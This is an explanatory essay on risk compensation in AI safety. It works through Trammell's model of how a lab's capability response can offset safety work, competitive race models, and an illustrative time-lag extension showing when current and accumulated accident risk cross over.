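# How delayed responses change the measured effect of safety work on accident risk

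## How can work that makes a system safer change accident risk in two directions?

When engineers make a system safer, people may start to use it differently. Drivers with better brakes may leave themselves less room to stop, and a company with a more reliable AI model may hand it more work. Researchers call this risk compensation, and economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety. In a lecture surveying injury research, James Hedlund described the theory as the claim that people "use up" the added safety by acting more riskily. The amount they use up ranges from almost nothing to more than the whole gain, and their behaviour can change long after the safety measure is introduced.

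Suppose an insurer uses an AI system that decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 20 of them badly wrong. Engineers add a second check on every decision, which halves the failures to 10 a month. For a year nothing else changes. Then the managers, who had kept the system away from most of their business because of its errors, see the better record and give it 30,000 claims a month. The second check still works as well as it did at first, but the system now gets 30 claims badly wrong each month, 50% more than before the engineers added the check.

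In this case, risk per use fell from 2 failures in 1,000 claims to 1 in 1,000 and stayed there. Accident probability, the chance that a system causes a specified harm within a stated period across all its use, fell and then rose. If one failure in 200 ruins a customer and failures occur independently, the chance of at least one ruined customer in a given month was about 9.5% before the safeguard, 4.9% during the following year and 13.9% once the managers had tripled the workload. The Cato Institute's *safety any price* makes much the same distinction for consumer goods, between "exposure risks", which belong to a particular product or activity, and "injury risks", which add up over a month or a year.

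The safeguard lowers the risk per use, which is what a customer with a single claim should care about. Anyone worried about even one disaster should instead care about the total risk across all uses.

In real data, total casualties and casualties per user can change at the same time. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes a five-year comparison by Herms of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, which explains part of the gap, but those crossings still had about twice as many casualties per pedestrian. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. The extra foot traffic counts as an effect of the paint only if the paint attracted it, and the city may instead have painted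 crossings that were already busy.

### The parts of the effect

The *direct effect* of a safety measure is the change in accident probability it causes while capability and use stay the same. For the insurer, this is 10 fewer failures a month (failure counts are easier to add up than probabilities, and here both move in the same direction). The *capability response* is the later increase, caused by the measure, in how capable the system is, how widely people deploy it or how freely they use it. The *lag* is the time between the measure and the response, which here is a year. The *short-run effect* is the change in accident probability before the response, and the *long-run effect* is the change once the response is complete. For the insurer, the short-run effect is minus 10 failures a month and the long-run effect is plus 10.

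The safeguard's effect depends on whether it caused the insurer to triple the workload. If the insurer had planned to triple it anyway, the system would have produced 60 failures a month without the safeguard. The safeguard then cut failures from 60 to 30, and there was no compensation. The insurer's monthly records would look the same in either case, because nobody wrote down what the managers would have done without the safeguard.

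Risk compensation is the capability response counted as an offset to the direct effect. Dividing the long-run offset by the direct effect gives the *compensation ratio*, r. If the safeguard is what moved the managers, the insurer's ratio depends on how far they went:

| Claims per month after the response | Failures per month | Compensation | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | none | 0 |
| 15,000 | 15 | partial | 0.5 |
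| 20,000 | 20 | full | 1 |
| 30,000 | 30 | more than full | 2 |

Evans uses an equivalent formula. He takes the safety change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, and multiplies it by (1 + f) to get the actual change. His f is the negative of the compensation ratio, so f = −1 means that users cancelled the entire gain, and anything below −1 means that the measure reduced safety.

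He found examples almost everywhere on this scale. For laws that oblige drivers to wear seat belts he puts f between −0.1 and 0.2. Drivers used up a tenth of the benefit at most, then, and they may even have become more careful. A test-track experiment that he ran with Herman in 1976 lies further along. Drivers waited at a junction and judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with the engine at full power and sometimes with its acceleration restricted. The stronger acceleration was worth an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin. With it, drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the margin. (That is a ratio for safety margins. Nobody crashed, so it gives no ratio for accidents.)

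Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because he thought it covered too narrow a range of behaviour and assumed that people were trading safety for something else. He preferred "human behavior feedback". His complaint seems fair, and r is best read as the size of an offset, whatever people's motives.

The *sign* of an effect is minus if the safety measure lowers accident probability and plus if it raises it. A study can find the sign only for its *evaluation window*, the period over which it measures outcomes after the measure, though people tend to talk as if a measure had one sign. Studies with different windows can therefore reach different results without any arithmetical mistake. A study of the insurer's first year would count 120 failures where 240 would otherwise have occurred, and would report a large benefit. A study of the second year alone would count 360 against 240 and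 report harm. A third team that added up both years would get 480, exactly the number to expect without the safeguard, and might conclude that the second check did nothing.

### What resembles risk compensation

A safety measure can work less well than expected for reasons other than risk compensation. Some of these are easy to confuse with risk compensation because they can also leave total harm higher than the engineers hoped.

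In *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) distinguishes two ways an AI lab might respond to safety work done by others. It might cut its own safety effort, which is *crowding out*, or build or deploy more capable systems, which is *risk compensation*.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model how a developer can rely on work that the law requires of someone else, an effect closely related to crowding out. One firm builds a general-purpose AI model and a second firm adapts it for a particular use. The simplest version of their game can be illustrated with invented numbers. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the firms split evenly (in the full game they bargain over the split), and each firm's cost is the square of the safety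 it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, because any more would add more to its cost than to its revenue, and the product ends up with 2 units.

Now a regulator requires the second firm to deliver a safety level of at least 1.75. The first firm can stop working on safety, since the second must reach 1.75 anyway. Doing so costs the second firm about 3.06 and it earns 3.5, so it stays in the market. The first firm also earns 3.5 but spends nothing, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.5. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.75, and capability plays no part in the drop. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen safety floors for both firms remove this problem, but a floor on safety work does not by itself stop anyone from deploying a safe system more widely.

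Safety research can also produce new capabilities directly. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Trammell suggests that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable with releasing more capable ones. He distinguishes this effect, which would be risk compensation, from the possibility that RLHF directly helped labs develop more advanced capabilities. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, rejects the broader claim that this research did more harm than good.

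Risk compensation happens only when people notice that a system is safer, so an increase in risk that would have happened without anyone noticing has another cause. Evans makes this point about the protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers don't know about and so can't respond to. A training method that makes a model more capable does so whether or not anyone notices that the model is safer.

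Safety gains are hard to separate from capability gains in practice, partly because common measures of AI safety also measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of several dozen language models a general capability score and checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability among chat models. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A correlation across models can't show that safety work increased capability, since a bigger training run may raise both. But it does mean that a lab could report a better alignment score without outsiders being able to tell whether alignment or capability had improved.

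Some techniques may also add risk even if developers do not become less careful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that certain alignment methods plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because fine-grained control over a model's behaviour is useful to malicious people too. This harm comes from the technique itself, so it would be a mistake to count it as compensation.

Accidents can also fall and later climb back because a safeguard has decayed, which looks much like a delayed capability response. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, describes how updates to a system's prompts, memory or tools can accidentally remove working safety behaviour while preserving or even improving the system's competence. Risk per use can help distinguish the two cases, since it rises when a safeguard decays but stayed low at the insurer. However,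 if the managers respond by giving the system harder claims, failures per claim rise as well. A better check is to run the current system on the original claims, which it will still pass if people have only relied more on the safeguard, but fail if the safeguard has decayed.

### Trammell's claim about lags

Risk compensation had come up in discussions of AI before 2024. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) listed four problems that could make alignment work counterproductive, and Trammell credits it with informally discussing risk compensation under the name "the dangerous valley problem". Most of his own post is a model of when a lab's response would outweigh the safety gain, and the claim about time takes up only a few sentences near the end.

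Safety work by outsiders lowers accident risk if the lab has already decided how capable a system to deploy. If the outsiders act first, the lab can take their work into account when it decides, and the risk could rise or fall. Trammell thinks reality is a mix of the two cases, because people adjust to each other's work, but only after a lag. Between the safety work and the matching increase in capability or deployment, he writes, accident probability is "unambiguously lower". He gives this as one of two reasons to expect that such increases usually offset only part of the safety gain. He adds that the lag also makes the long-run effect harder to know. A researcher who published a safety paper last month and has seen no faster deployment since has learned very little about the paper's eventual effect.

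He used cars to explain why the lag might be long. Drivers need time to find out that their cars have become safer, for instance by seeing fewer friends and relatives injured. They need more time to change their habits, and the authorities need time to change things like speed limits. So a study that finds no jump in accidents soon after a safety measure could have been done too early to detect one.

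The second half of the claim, that a lag hides the long-run effect, follows almost from logic alone. The first half, despite the word "unambiguously", holds only if the measure works and nobody responds ahead of time. A lab that expects a safeguard to be ready in the spring may plan a bigger release for the same month, in which case there is no safer interval. The lag can also be very short. In the experiment at the junction, drivers used up most of their extra margin after only a few practice starts, presumably because they could feel the difference in the car. People can't feel a statistical improvement in a rare kind of failure, so they would probably respond to it more slowly, though that is a guess.

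Anyone who believes in compensation can explain away a null result indefinitely by saying that the response hasn't come yet. The claim can be tested only if somebody specifies how long the lag should be in a given field.

Trammell offered no such figure for AI. He presented the point as a theoretical argument, said he did not know whether compensation in AI would be large or small, and asked readers for any work that had tried to estimate it for catastrophic risks. Commenters on his post debated whether the model fits AI labs, but none produced an estimate.

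## When would the response cancel the safety gain, or more than cancel it?

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell shows that the compensation ratio can exceed 1 without recklessness: a developer who knows the risk exactly and weighs it sensibly may still respond to safety work in a way that makes an accident more likely than before. His model has one AI lab that makes one decision, and the result takes only a few lines of algebra.

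### One lab and one decision

People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab sees this and chooses C, a single number for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system then either causes a catastrophe or proves safe, and the chance that it proves safe is

exp(−C/S).

The ratio C/S is the *hazard index*. The accident probability is 0% at an index of 0, 39% at 0.5, and 63% at 1. The direct effect of doubling S while C stays the same is to halve the index.

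The lab's utility is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k if the system proves safe. Since a lab with C = 0 gets k, this constant measures how much better life without the technology is than the catastrophe, in the lab's eyes. If k is negative, the lab would rather have the catastrophe than go without. (Writing the benefit simply as C is less restrictive than it looks, because Trammell defines a unit of capability as whatever adds one unit of utility.) The lab therefore wants to maximise

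exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Raising C a little makes success more valuable and also less likely. The derivative with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S],

which is zero when C + k = S. So the lab chooses C = S − k, as long as S exceeds k. If it doesn't, even the first bit of capability costs more in risk than it brings in benefit, and the lab leaves C at 0. Putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives a hazard index of 1 − k/S and a survival probability of

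exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If k = 0, S drops out and safety work has no effect on survival. If k is positive, more safety work shrinks k/S, which raises the index towards 1 and makes survival less likely. Once the lab has responded, safety work helps only if k is negative. The table shows the effect of doubling S from 2 to 4.

| k | C before and after | Accident probability before | With S doubled and C unchanged | After the lab's response | r |
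|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3, then 5 | 77.7% | 52.8% | 71.3% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2, then 4 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 1 |
| 1 | 1, then 3 | 39.3% | 22.1% | 52.8% | 1.8 |

The sign of the change in risk is useful, but the percentages aren't forecasts. A lab with k = 0 accepts a 63% chance of catastrophe however much safety work there is, and that number follows directly from the choice of an exponential.

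The sign depends on k because the lab weighs proportional gains against proportional losses. One more unit of C raises utility by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers survival by a fraction 1/S, so the lab raises C until the two are equal. Doubling S halves the loss, and the lab then raises C until C + k has doubled. If k is 0, C doubles too, and C/S stays the same. If k is 1, C has to go from 1 to 3 for C + k to go from 2 to 4, so C/S rises. A lab with a positive k has something to lose, so it holds C well down while the technology is dangerous and has more room to raise it when safety improves.

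Trammell thinks a positive k is the more typical case, and aviation makes his result look less strange. Safety work led many more people to fly. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The expected utility of the lab with k = 1 also rises, from 1.21 to 1.89, even though the catastrophe has become more likely. Other people may not share that gain. A lab that ignores most of the harm to outsiders will accept risks that they would refuse, and safety work that brings a system just under the lab's own threshold can lead to a deployment that everyone else would have preferred to avoid.

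### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

We can also read this result in economic terms, with the lab as a shopper choosing between two goods, capability and survival, where more of one means less of the other. When S doubles, the lab can have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so it gives up less survival for each unit of capability it adds.

Trammell compares this to better carrot farming. Cheaper carrots make people buy more carrots, but the effect on potatoes depends on the shopper. Someone who finds the two interchangeable will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes. Someone who likes a fixed ratio of the two in a stew will spend some of the savings on extra potatoes. Here, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. A lab with k = 0 is exactly between these shoppers and keeps its chance of survival the same. With a positive k,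 the lab values survival even without any capability, so it can do without capability when that would add a lot of risk, and it trades some survival for capability when the added risk is smaller.

In this model, safety research is a poor first choice for reducing accident risk, just as subsidising carrots would be a poor first choice for getting people to eat more potatoes.

### Other risk formulas and mistaken labs

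Trammell argues that his results extend beyond the exponential to any risk formula in which more safety work multiplies the capability allowed at every level of risk by the same factor. He gives S/(C + S) as another survival formula of this kind, but it is a poor example because the lab's expected utility then keeps rising with C whenever S exceeds k, so no level of capability is best for the lab.

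A better example came up when a commenter objected that some useful applications of AI pose no threat of catastrophe. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the highest level of capability that is still harmless, and he tried a formula in which risk rises slowly at first, with survival equal to 1 − C²/S. A lab with k = 0 then chooses C = √(S/3), and survival is two thirds whatever S is, so compensation is again full. With k = 1, the same formula gives an accident probability of 11% at S = 1 and 20% at S = 5. If the lab had kept C at its S = 1 level, the extra safety work would have cut the risk to about 2%, so the compensation ratio is 2. The risks are much lower than under the exponential formula, but more safety work still raises them.

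Sideways stretching is an assumption, and some safety work doesn't fit it. Suppose a lab can release a moderate system worth 10 with a 90% chance of survival, or an advanced one worth 15 with a 50% chance, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The lab prefers the moderate system, whose expected value is 9 rather than 7.5, and accepts a 10% risk. If researchers raise the advanced system's chance of survival to 65%, its expected value becomes 9.75, so the lab switches and the risk rises to 35%. If they instead raise the moderate system's chance to 97%, the lab still releases that system and the risk falls to 3%. Trammell therefore advises people who worry about compensation to focus, other things being equal, on improving the safety of the system a lab was going to deploy anyway. He also points out that safety work can't always help less capable systems more, because there is no risk to remove at C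 = 0, so its benefit has to grow with capability over some range.

The lab in the table overcompensated even though it knew everything, so a lab doesn't have to overrate safety measures to overcompensate. But labs can also be wrong about the risk. If a lab always believes that twice as much safety work has happened as really has, it chooses C = 2S − k. The accident probability is then higher than before at every S, but further safety work still changes it in the same direction.

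Misjudging how much an *improvement* achieves does change the result. A lab with k = 0 compensates exactly in full when it judges the improvement correctly. Suppose S doubles. If the lab thinks that safety has quadrupled, it quadruples C and the hazard index doubles. If it thinks that safety has improved by only 41%, it raises C by 41% and the index falls by 29%. Considering only this effect, the best safety work is work that achieves more than people think. Secret safety work would be better still, but a lab generally has to know about a technique to use it.

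### A ceiling on useful capability

So far the lab has always had some use for more capability, and this is probably the least realistic part of the model. More capable systems cost more to build and run, and at some point extra speed, scale or freedom brings no further benefit. Suppose that this happens at C = 3. With k = 1, the lab's choice follows the old formula until S reaches 4 and then stops moving:

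| S | C without a ceiling | Accident probability | C with a ceiling of 3 | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39.3% | 1 | 39.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 52.8% | 3 | 52.8% |
| 6 | 5 | 56.5% | 3 | 39.3% |
| 12 | 11 | 60.0% | 3 | 22.1% |
| 30 | 29 | 62.0% | 3 | 9.5% |

With the ceiling, the probability of survival is U-shaped in S. Survival is certain when the technology is too dangerous to use, becomes less likely as safety work encourages the lab to use it, and becomes more likely again once the lab has nothing left to gain from pushing further. A safety programme that starts at S = 2 has to triple S before the accident probability returns to its starting level, so someone who judged it at S = 4 would call it a failure.

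Commercial aviation is now far up the right-hand side of the U. Flying as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines have almost no reason to respond to a safety improvement by flying less carefully. Trammell grants that a sharp ceiling exaggerates this, since making planes 1% safer would presumably make pilots slightly more careless. In NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, driving slightly faster can noticeably raise a driver's chance of winning, so drivers give up some of that chance when they are cautious. Trammell thinks this is a large part of why the evidence for compensation is especially strong there.

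He also asks what would happen if heroin became as safe as alcohol. Heroin now kills fewer people than alcohol, mainly because its dangers put most people off. If it were that safe and, as he supposes, more enjoyable than alcohol, more people would probably use it than now drink, so it would kill more people than alcohol does.

Trammell expects compensation to be more than full when people would rather go without the technology than suffer the catastrophe, and when fear of the catastrophe is also keeping them far below the ceiling. He thinks compensation is usually only partial because one of these conditions often fails, more often the second.

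### Several developers in competition

A single lab can choose not to deploy and live without the technology, but a lab with rivals may not have that option. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model of this competition, in which each company can accept more risk in return for better performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle that imagines researchers finding a cheap way to align many AI systems and telling every company about it, yet several years later the deployed systems are as risky as before.

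In the model, the breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Because higher performance is now less dangerous, companies raise performance to beat one another, which can cancel the entire safety gain. They can do this only up to the *performance boundary*, where any further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't trade any more safety for performance, so safety work always lowers the risk. The boundary has the same effect as Trammell's ceiling. Safety work may therefore be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary.

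Modeling Cooperation is much more sceptical than Trammell about compensation of more than 100%. It says a net rise in risk requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the contest, a combination it calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The first requirement looks much like the sideways stretching that Trammell's main result depends on, so the disagreement may come down to whether real safety techniques meet it. A method for supervising today's models may do nothing for much stronger ones, in which case it gives nobody a reason to build them. But Modeling Cooperation admits that a safety improvement could help researchers push out the boundary itself. Some compensation would then occur even when companies are at the boundary, though probably less than when they are far below it.

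In a numerical economic model, the labs' response also cancels part of the safety gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%, an illustrative figure borrowed from a published scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs raise the share of computing power they put into capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For larger improvements in safety research, their response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

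When safety research starts out worse, the labs' response adds to the safety gain instead. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in Gan's baseline, the labs race at full speed, with 95% of their computing power in capability research, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline would lower the risk to 81% if the labs kept the same speed. But they also slow down, because each month of delay now produces more safety knowledge, and the risk falls to 75%.

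Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar with two firms. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves to stay level with the threshold. A faster-rising threshold makes pacing easier to sustain but never rules out racing. By contrast, a lower chance of disaster at any given distance above the threshold favours racing.

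The response seems to depend on whether the safeguards already exist or are still being developed. A finished safeguard makes it less dangerous to go ahead now, which is the case Trammell models. A research programme that will deliver better safeguards next year gives people a reason to wait. Most real safety work presumably does some of both.

Competition can raise risk even when firms have no safety measure to respond to. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school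 where two of the three researchers work, explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

In Trammell's terms, competition of this kind lowers k, because a lab that refuses to deploy still has to live with somebody else's version of the technology. In his formula, a lower k means more risk to begin with but a smaller compensation ratio. However, rivalry also makes a small lead valuable, as in motor racing, which gives a lab more reason to use any extra safety to get ahead. The theory doesn't show which effect is stronger.

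Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can leave room for both speed and safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a comparable result for the price of computing power. If both safety and performance improve with spending, but the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough with performance, then cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely. Both results concern extra resources rather than reactions to a safety measure, so they aren't examples of risk compensation. But they are a reason not to credit a subsidy for "safe AI" with a benefit just because some of the money goes to safety.

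### When only the careful labs adopt a safeguard

Another argument, from 2026, is that safety research can raise risk without making any lab bolder. Researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, but no law requires it, so only the careful labs adopt it. Those labs fall behind because testing takes time and computing power, and they may also turn down profitable contracts. More capable models attract more investment and help to build their successors, which widens the gap. The lab that ends up leading is more reckless than the one that would have led without the research.

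This is a change in which labs lead, and the usual test for compensation would miss it because every lab is at least as careful as before. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that safeguards slow labs down. Some do, but a safeguard that makes a model more reliable may win customers. The argument also assumes that reckless labs carry on at full speed when a competitor slows, which the race models partly contradict. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm credibly commits to moving carefully, its rivals should slow down too, since all would suffer from a catastrophe.

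In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three labs to the same share would cut the risk to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. If the lab cuts back less, its rivals' reaction depends on how much of the labs' future value goes to the winner, and they speed up if that amount is small enough. Gan also assumes that all labs pose the same danger at the same speed, so his result can't rule out that a reckless leader is worse than a careful one.

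*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied how much risk participants faced in a simulated race. Their unsafe choices followed the state of the competition rather than the level of risk. If developers behaved the same way, making the technology safer would not tempt them to take more risk, and compensation would be close to zero. A careful lab that fell behind might still abandon its safeguards. However, a simplified game is weak evidence about how companies would behave.

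The obvious remedy of helping careful labs keep up can increase the risk of a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer typically makes a disaster less likely if the developer is far more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes one more likely if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious. An enforced standard for everyone avoids uneven adoption, and the argument leads to a recommendation to spend more on policy and advocacy.

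### Are developers holding back at all?

The most direct objection to applying Trammell's model to AI came from a commenter on his post. Compensation requires what the commenter called "meaningful restraint", which means that developers must be giving up a lot that they would do if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter saw no such restraint and thought there might never be any. Developers who are already going as fast as they can can't speed up when a system becomes safer, so safety work reduces risk without being offset, as most people assume it does.

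The commenter thought it realistic that developers might become restrained in future, and that earlier safety work would then make them less worried and less restrained. But in that case the greatest danger would come from whichever developer most underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it might do good in the situation where compensation is strongest.

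Trammell largely accepted this. He agreed that safety concerns were not constraining developers much, and he expected compensation to be weak for as long as that lasted. But he thought there was a good chance it would change. If developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks, they would probably stop well short of what they would build if safety were no concern, and further safety work would then lead them to go further. He wrote this in 2024. By September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh note, the heads of several American AI companies had endorsed slowing down capability development, although that is easier than actually doing it.

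Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much restraint could matter. Labs under a common rule are so restrained that they put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, while racing labs put in 50%. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the restrained labs raise their share to 0.22%, nearly four times as much, and the racing labs raise theirs to 61%. The restrained labs' proportional response is far larger, as Trammell would predict, but their risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%, so strong restraint doesn't guarantee full compensation.

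If developers do become restrained, Trammell suggests considering measures other than making systems safer. A developer can learn from model evaluations that a system is more dangerous than it believed, which gives it a reason to lower C. A regulator could also require more safety work and cap capability at the same time. In the example with k = 1, if a rule had held C at 1 while S rose from 2 to 4, the accident probability would have been 22%, compared with 53% if the lab had chosen C itself.

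## How does a delay make the same measure look protective first and harmful later?

The model in *Notes on risk compensation* doesn't include time, because the lab chooses C only once. To see the effect of a delay, we can let the lab take several years to reach the C it wants. We added this extension to Trammell's model and invented its numbers for illustration.

Take a lab with k = 10, and let safety work S rise from 20 to 25. By the rule C = S − k, which comes from weighing extra capability against extra risk, the lab starts at C = 10 and eventually wants C = 15. The hazard index C/S is 0.5 before the measure. It drops to 10/25 = 0.4 as soon as the measure takes effect, and it ends at 15/25 = 0.6 once the lab has finished responding. The direct effect is a fall of 0.1 and the eventual offset is a rise of 0.2, so the compensation ratio r is 2. (This r compares changes in the index. If it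 compared accident probabilities under Trammell's formula, it would be about 1.9.)

The lab can't go from 10 to 15 overnight. Its managers have to become convinced that the safeguard works, and then they have to build the larger system and find uses for it. Suppose that each year the lab closes the same share of whatever gap is left. With a response half-life H of three years, that share is about 21% a year, so C reaches 12.5 after three years and 13.75 after six. The effect of the measure on the hazard index after t years is then

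effect(t) = −d + c × (1 − exp(−λt)),

where d is the direct effect, c is the eventual offset and λ = ln 2/H. The part in brackets is the share of the response that has happened so far. It starts at 0, reaches one half after H years and approaches 1. In the example,

effect(t) = −0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − exp(−0.231t)).

Trammell's formula gives the chance that a single deployment proves safe and includes no time period, so the calculation also has to assume one. Let exp(−C/S) be the chance of going ten years without an accident if C and S stay constant. An index of 0.5 then means a 4.9% chance of an accident each year. A different period would change the percentages below but not the dates.

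| Years after the measure | C | Hazard index | Chance of an accident so far | Same, without the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11.0 | 0.44 | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 13.75 | 0.55 | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| 9 | 14.4 | 0.575 | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| 12 | 14.7 | 0.59 | 47.2% | 45.1% |

The safeguard works equally well in every row. The lab is safer with it than without it for the first three years, and more dangerous after that.

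An equation like this describes the timing of a response but can't show that the response exists. Economists use similar equations for the rebound effect, the extra driving that follows when cars need less fuel per mile, and they disagree about whether the data support such an effect. Greene's *Rebound 2007* found that gasoline prices affected how much Americans drove between 1966 and 2007, but found no support for a direct effect of fuel efficiency.

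### Current risk and accumulated risk

The table contains two crossovers. At year 3 the hazard index is back at 0.5, and after that the lab is more likely to have an accident in the coming month than it would have been without the measure. But at year 3 the chance that the lab has had an accident since the measure is still lower, 12.8% against 13.9% without it, and it becomes higher only at about year 6.9.

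The dates differ because the later excess risk must first offset the reduction in risk accumulated over the safer years. By year 3, this accumulated reduction equals about 1.3 years of the full direct effect. The excess risk then grows slowly from zero and never exceeds 0.1 on the index, the size of the reduction on the first day. At year 6, more than a third of the accumulated reduction has not yet been offset.

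With r = 2, the eventual offset is twice the direct effect, so current risk rises above what it would have been without the measure once the response is half complete. Accumulated risk does so only once the response's average completion since the measure began reaches 50%. At year 3 that average is only 28%, because it includes the early months in which the lab had hardly responded. By the time the average reaches 50%, the response itself is about 80% complete.

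People are bad at working out an accumulated total from its flows. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, describes a test in which graduate students at an elite business school saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and had to draw how much water the tub held. They scored 46% on average. The hazard index is like the flow of water, and accumulated risk is like the level in the tub. After the index passes 0.5, it takes almost four more years for the measure to have done more harm than good, but it is easy to conclude that it already has when the index passes 0.5.

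Medical statisticians deal with the same pair of dates when they compare treatments. They distinguish the *hazard*, the risk of dying now among patients who are still alive, from *survival*, the share of patients who have lived this long. *Quantitative summaries of treatment effect estimates obtained with network meta-analysis* explains that a ranking by hazard does not depend on what happened earlier, while a ranking by survival reflects the whole effect up to that point. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a result of Liu and colleagues that if two survival curves cross once, the hazards must have crossed at least once, but that the hazards can cross without the survival curves ever crossing.

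If the lab retired its system after five years, the response would not have time to do net harm, even though it would have been harmful in the long run. Current risk would have been above the no-measure level for two years by then, but the chance of an accident over the system's whole life would be 21.4%, compared with 22.1% without the measure.

A safeguard can also seem to raise risk in later years when nobody has responded to it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 operators, half are careless and have a 40% chance of an accident each year, and half are careful and have a 2% chance. An accident puts an operator out of business. The safeguard permanently halves every operator's risk, and nobody's behaviour changes. In the first year, 10.5% of operators have an accident, against 21% without the safeguard. In the sixth year, the rate among those still in business is 5.9% with the safeguard and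 5.0% without it. The safeguard still halves each operator's risk, but the sixth-year rate is higher because more careless operators have stayed in business.

Hernán made this argument in 2010 about the opposite case, in which a harmful treatment seems to become protective because the most vulnerable patients have already died. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* re-examines his argument, and statisticians still debate how much the bias matters. For safety measures, a crossover in current risk is evidence of compensation only if the groups are still comparable when it happens.

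### How the date depends on the size of the response

Current risk crosses over when the share of the response that has happened equals 1/r. Solving for time gives

crossover time = H × log₂(r/(r − 1)),

which exists only if r is above 1. There is no equally neat formula for accumulated risk, but the date is easy to find numerically.

We can vary r in the same example by putting a ceiling on useful capability, as Trammell does. If the ceiling is 13, the lab stops there instead of at 15, the index ends at 13/25 = 0.52, and r is 1.2. r is 3 only if the lab overrates the measure and aims for C = 17.5.

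| r | Long-run hazard index | Current risk crosses over | Accumulated risk crosses over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | never | never |
| 1 | 0.50 | never | never |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | year 7.8 | year 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | year 4.8 | year 12.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | year 3 | year 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.70 | year 1.8 | year 3.8 |

The crossover dates are very sensitive to r when r is only slightly above 1. When r is 1.1, the crossover in accumulated risk comes after almost 48 years, by which time the system, and probably the lab, will no longer exist. So a measure can be harmful in the long run according to the equation and still reduce the number of accidents during the system's lifetime.

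When r is exactly 1, current risk gradually rises back towards its old level but never passes it. (Trammell notes that some writers reserve the term "risk homeostasis" for this case.) The measure still lowers total risk, because the risk avoided along the way adds up to about 4.3 years of the direct effect and is not offset later.

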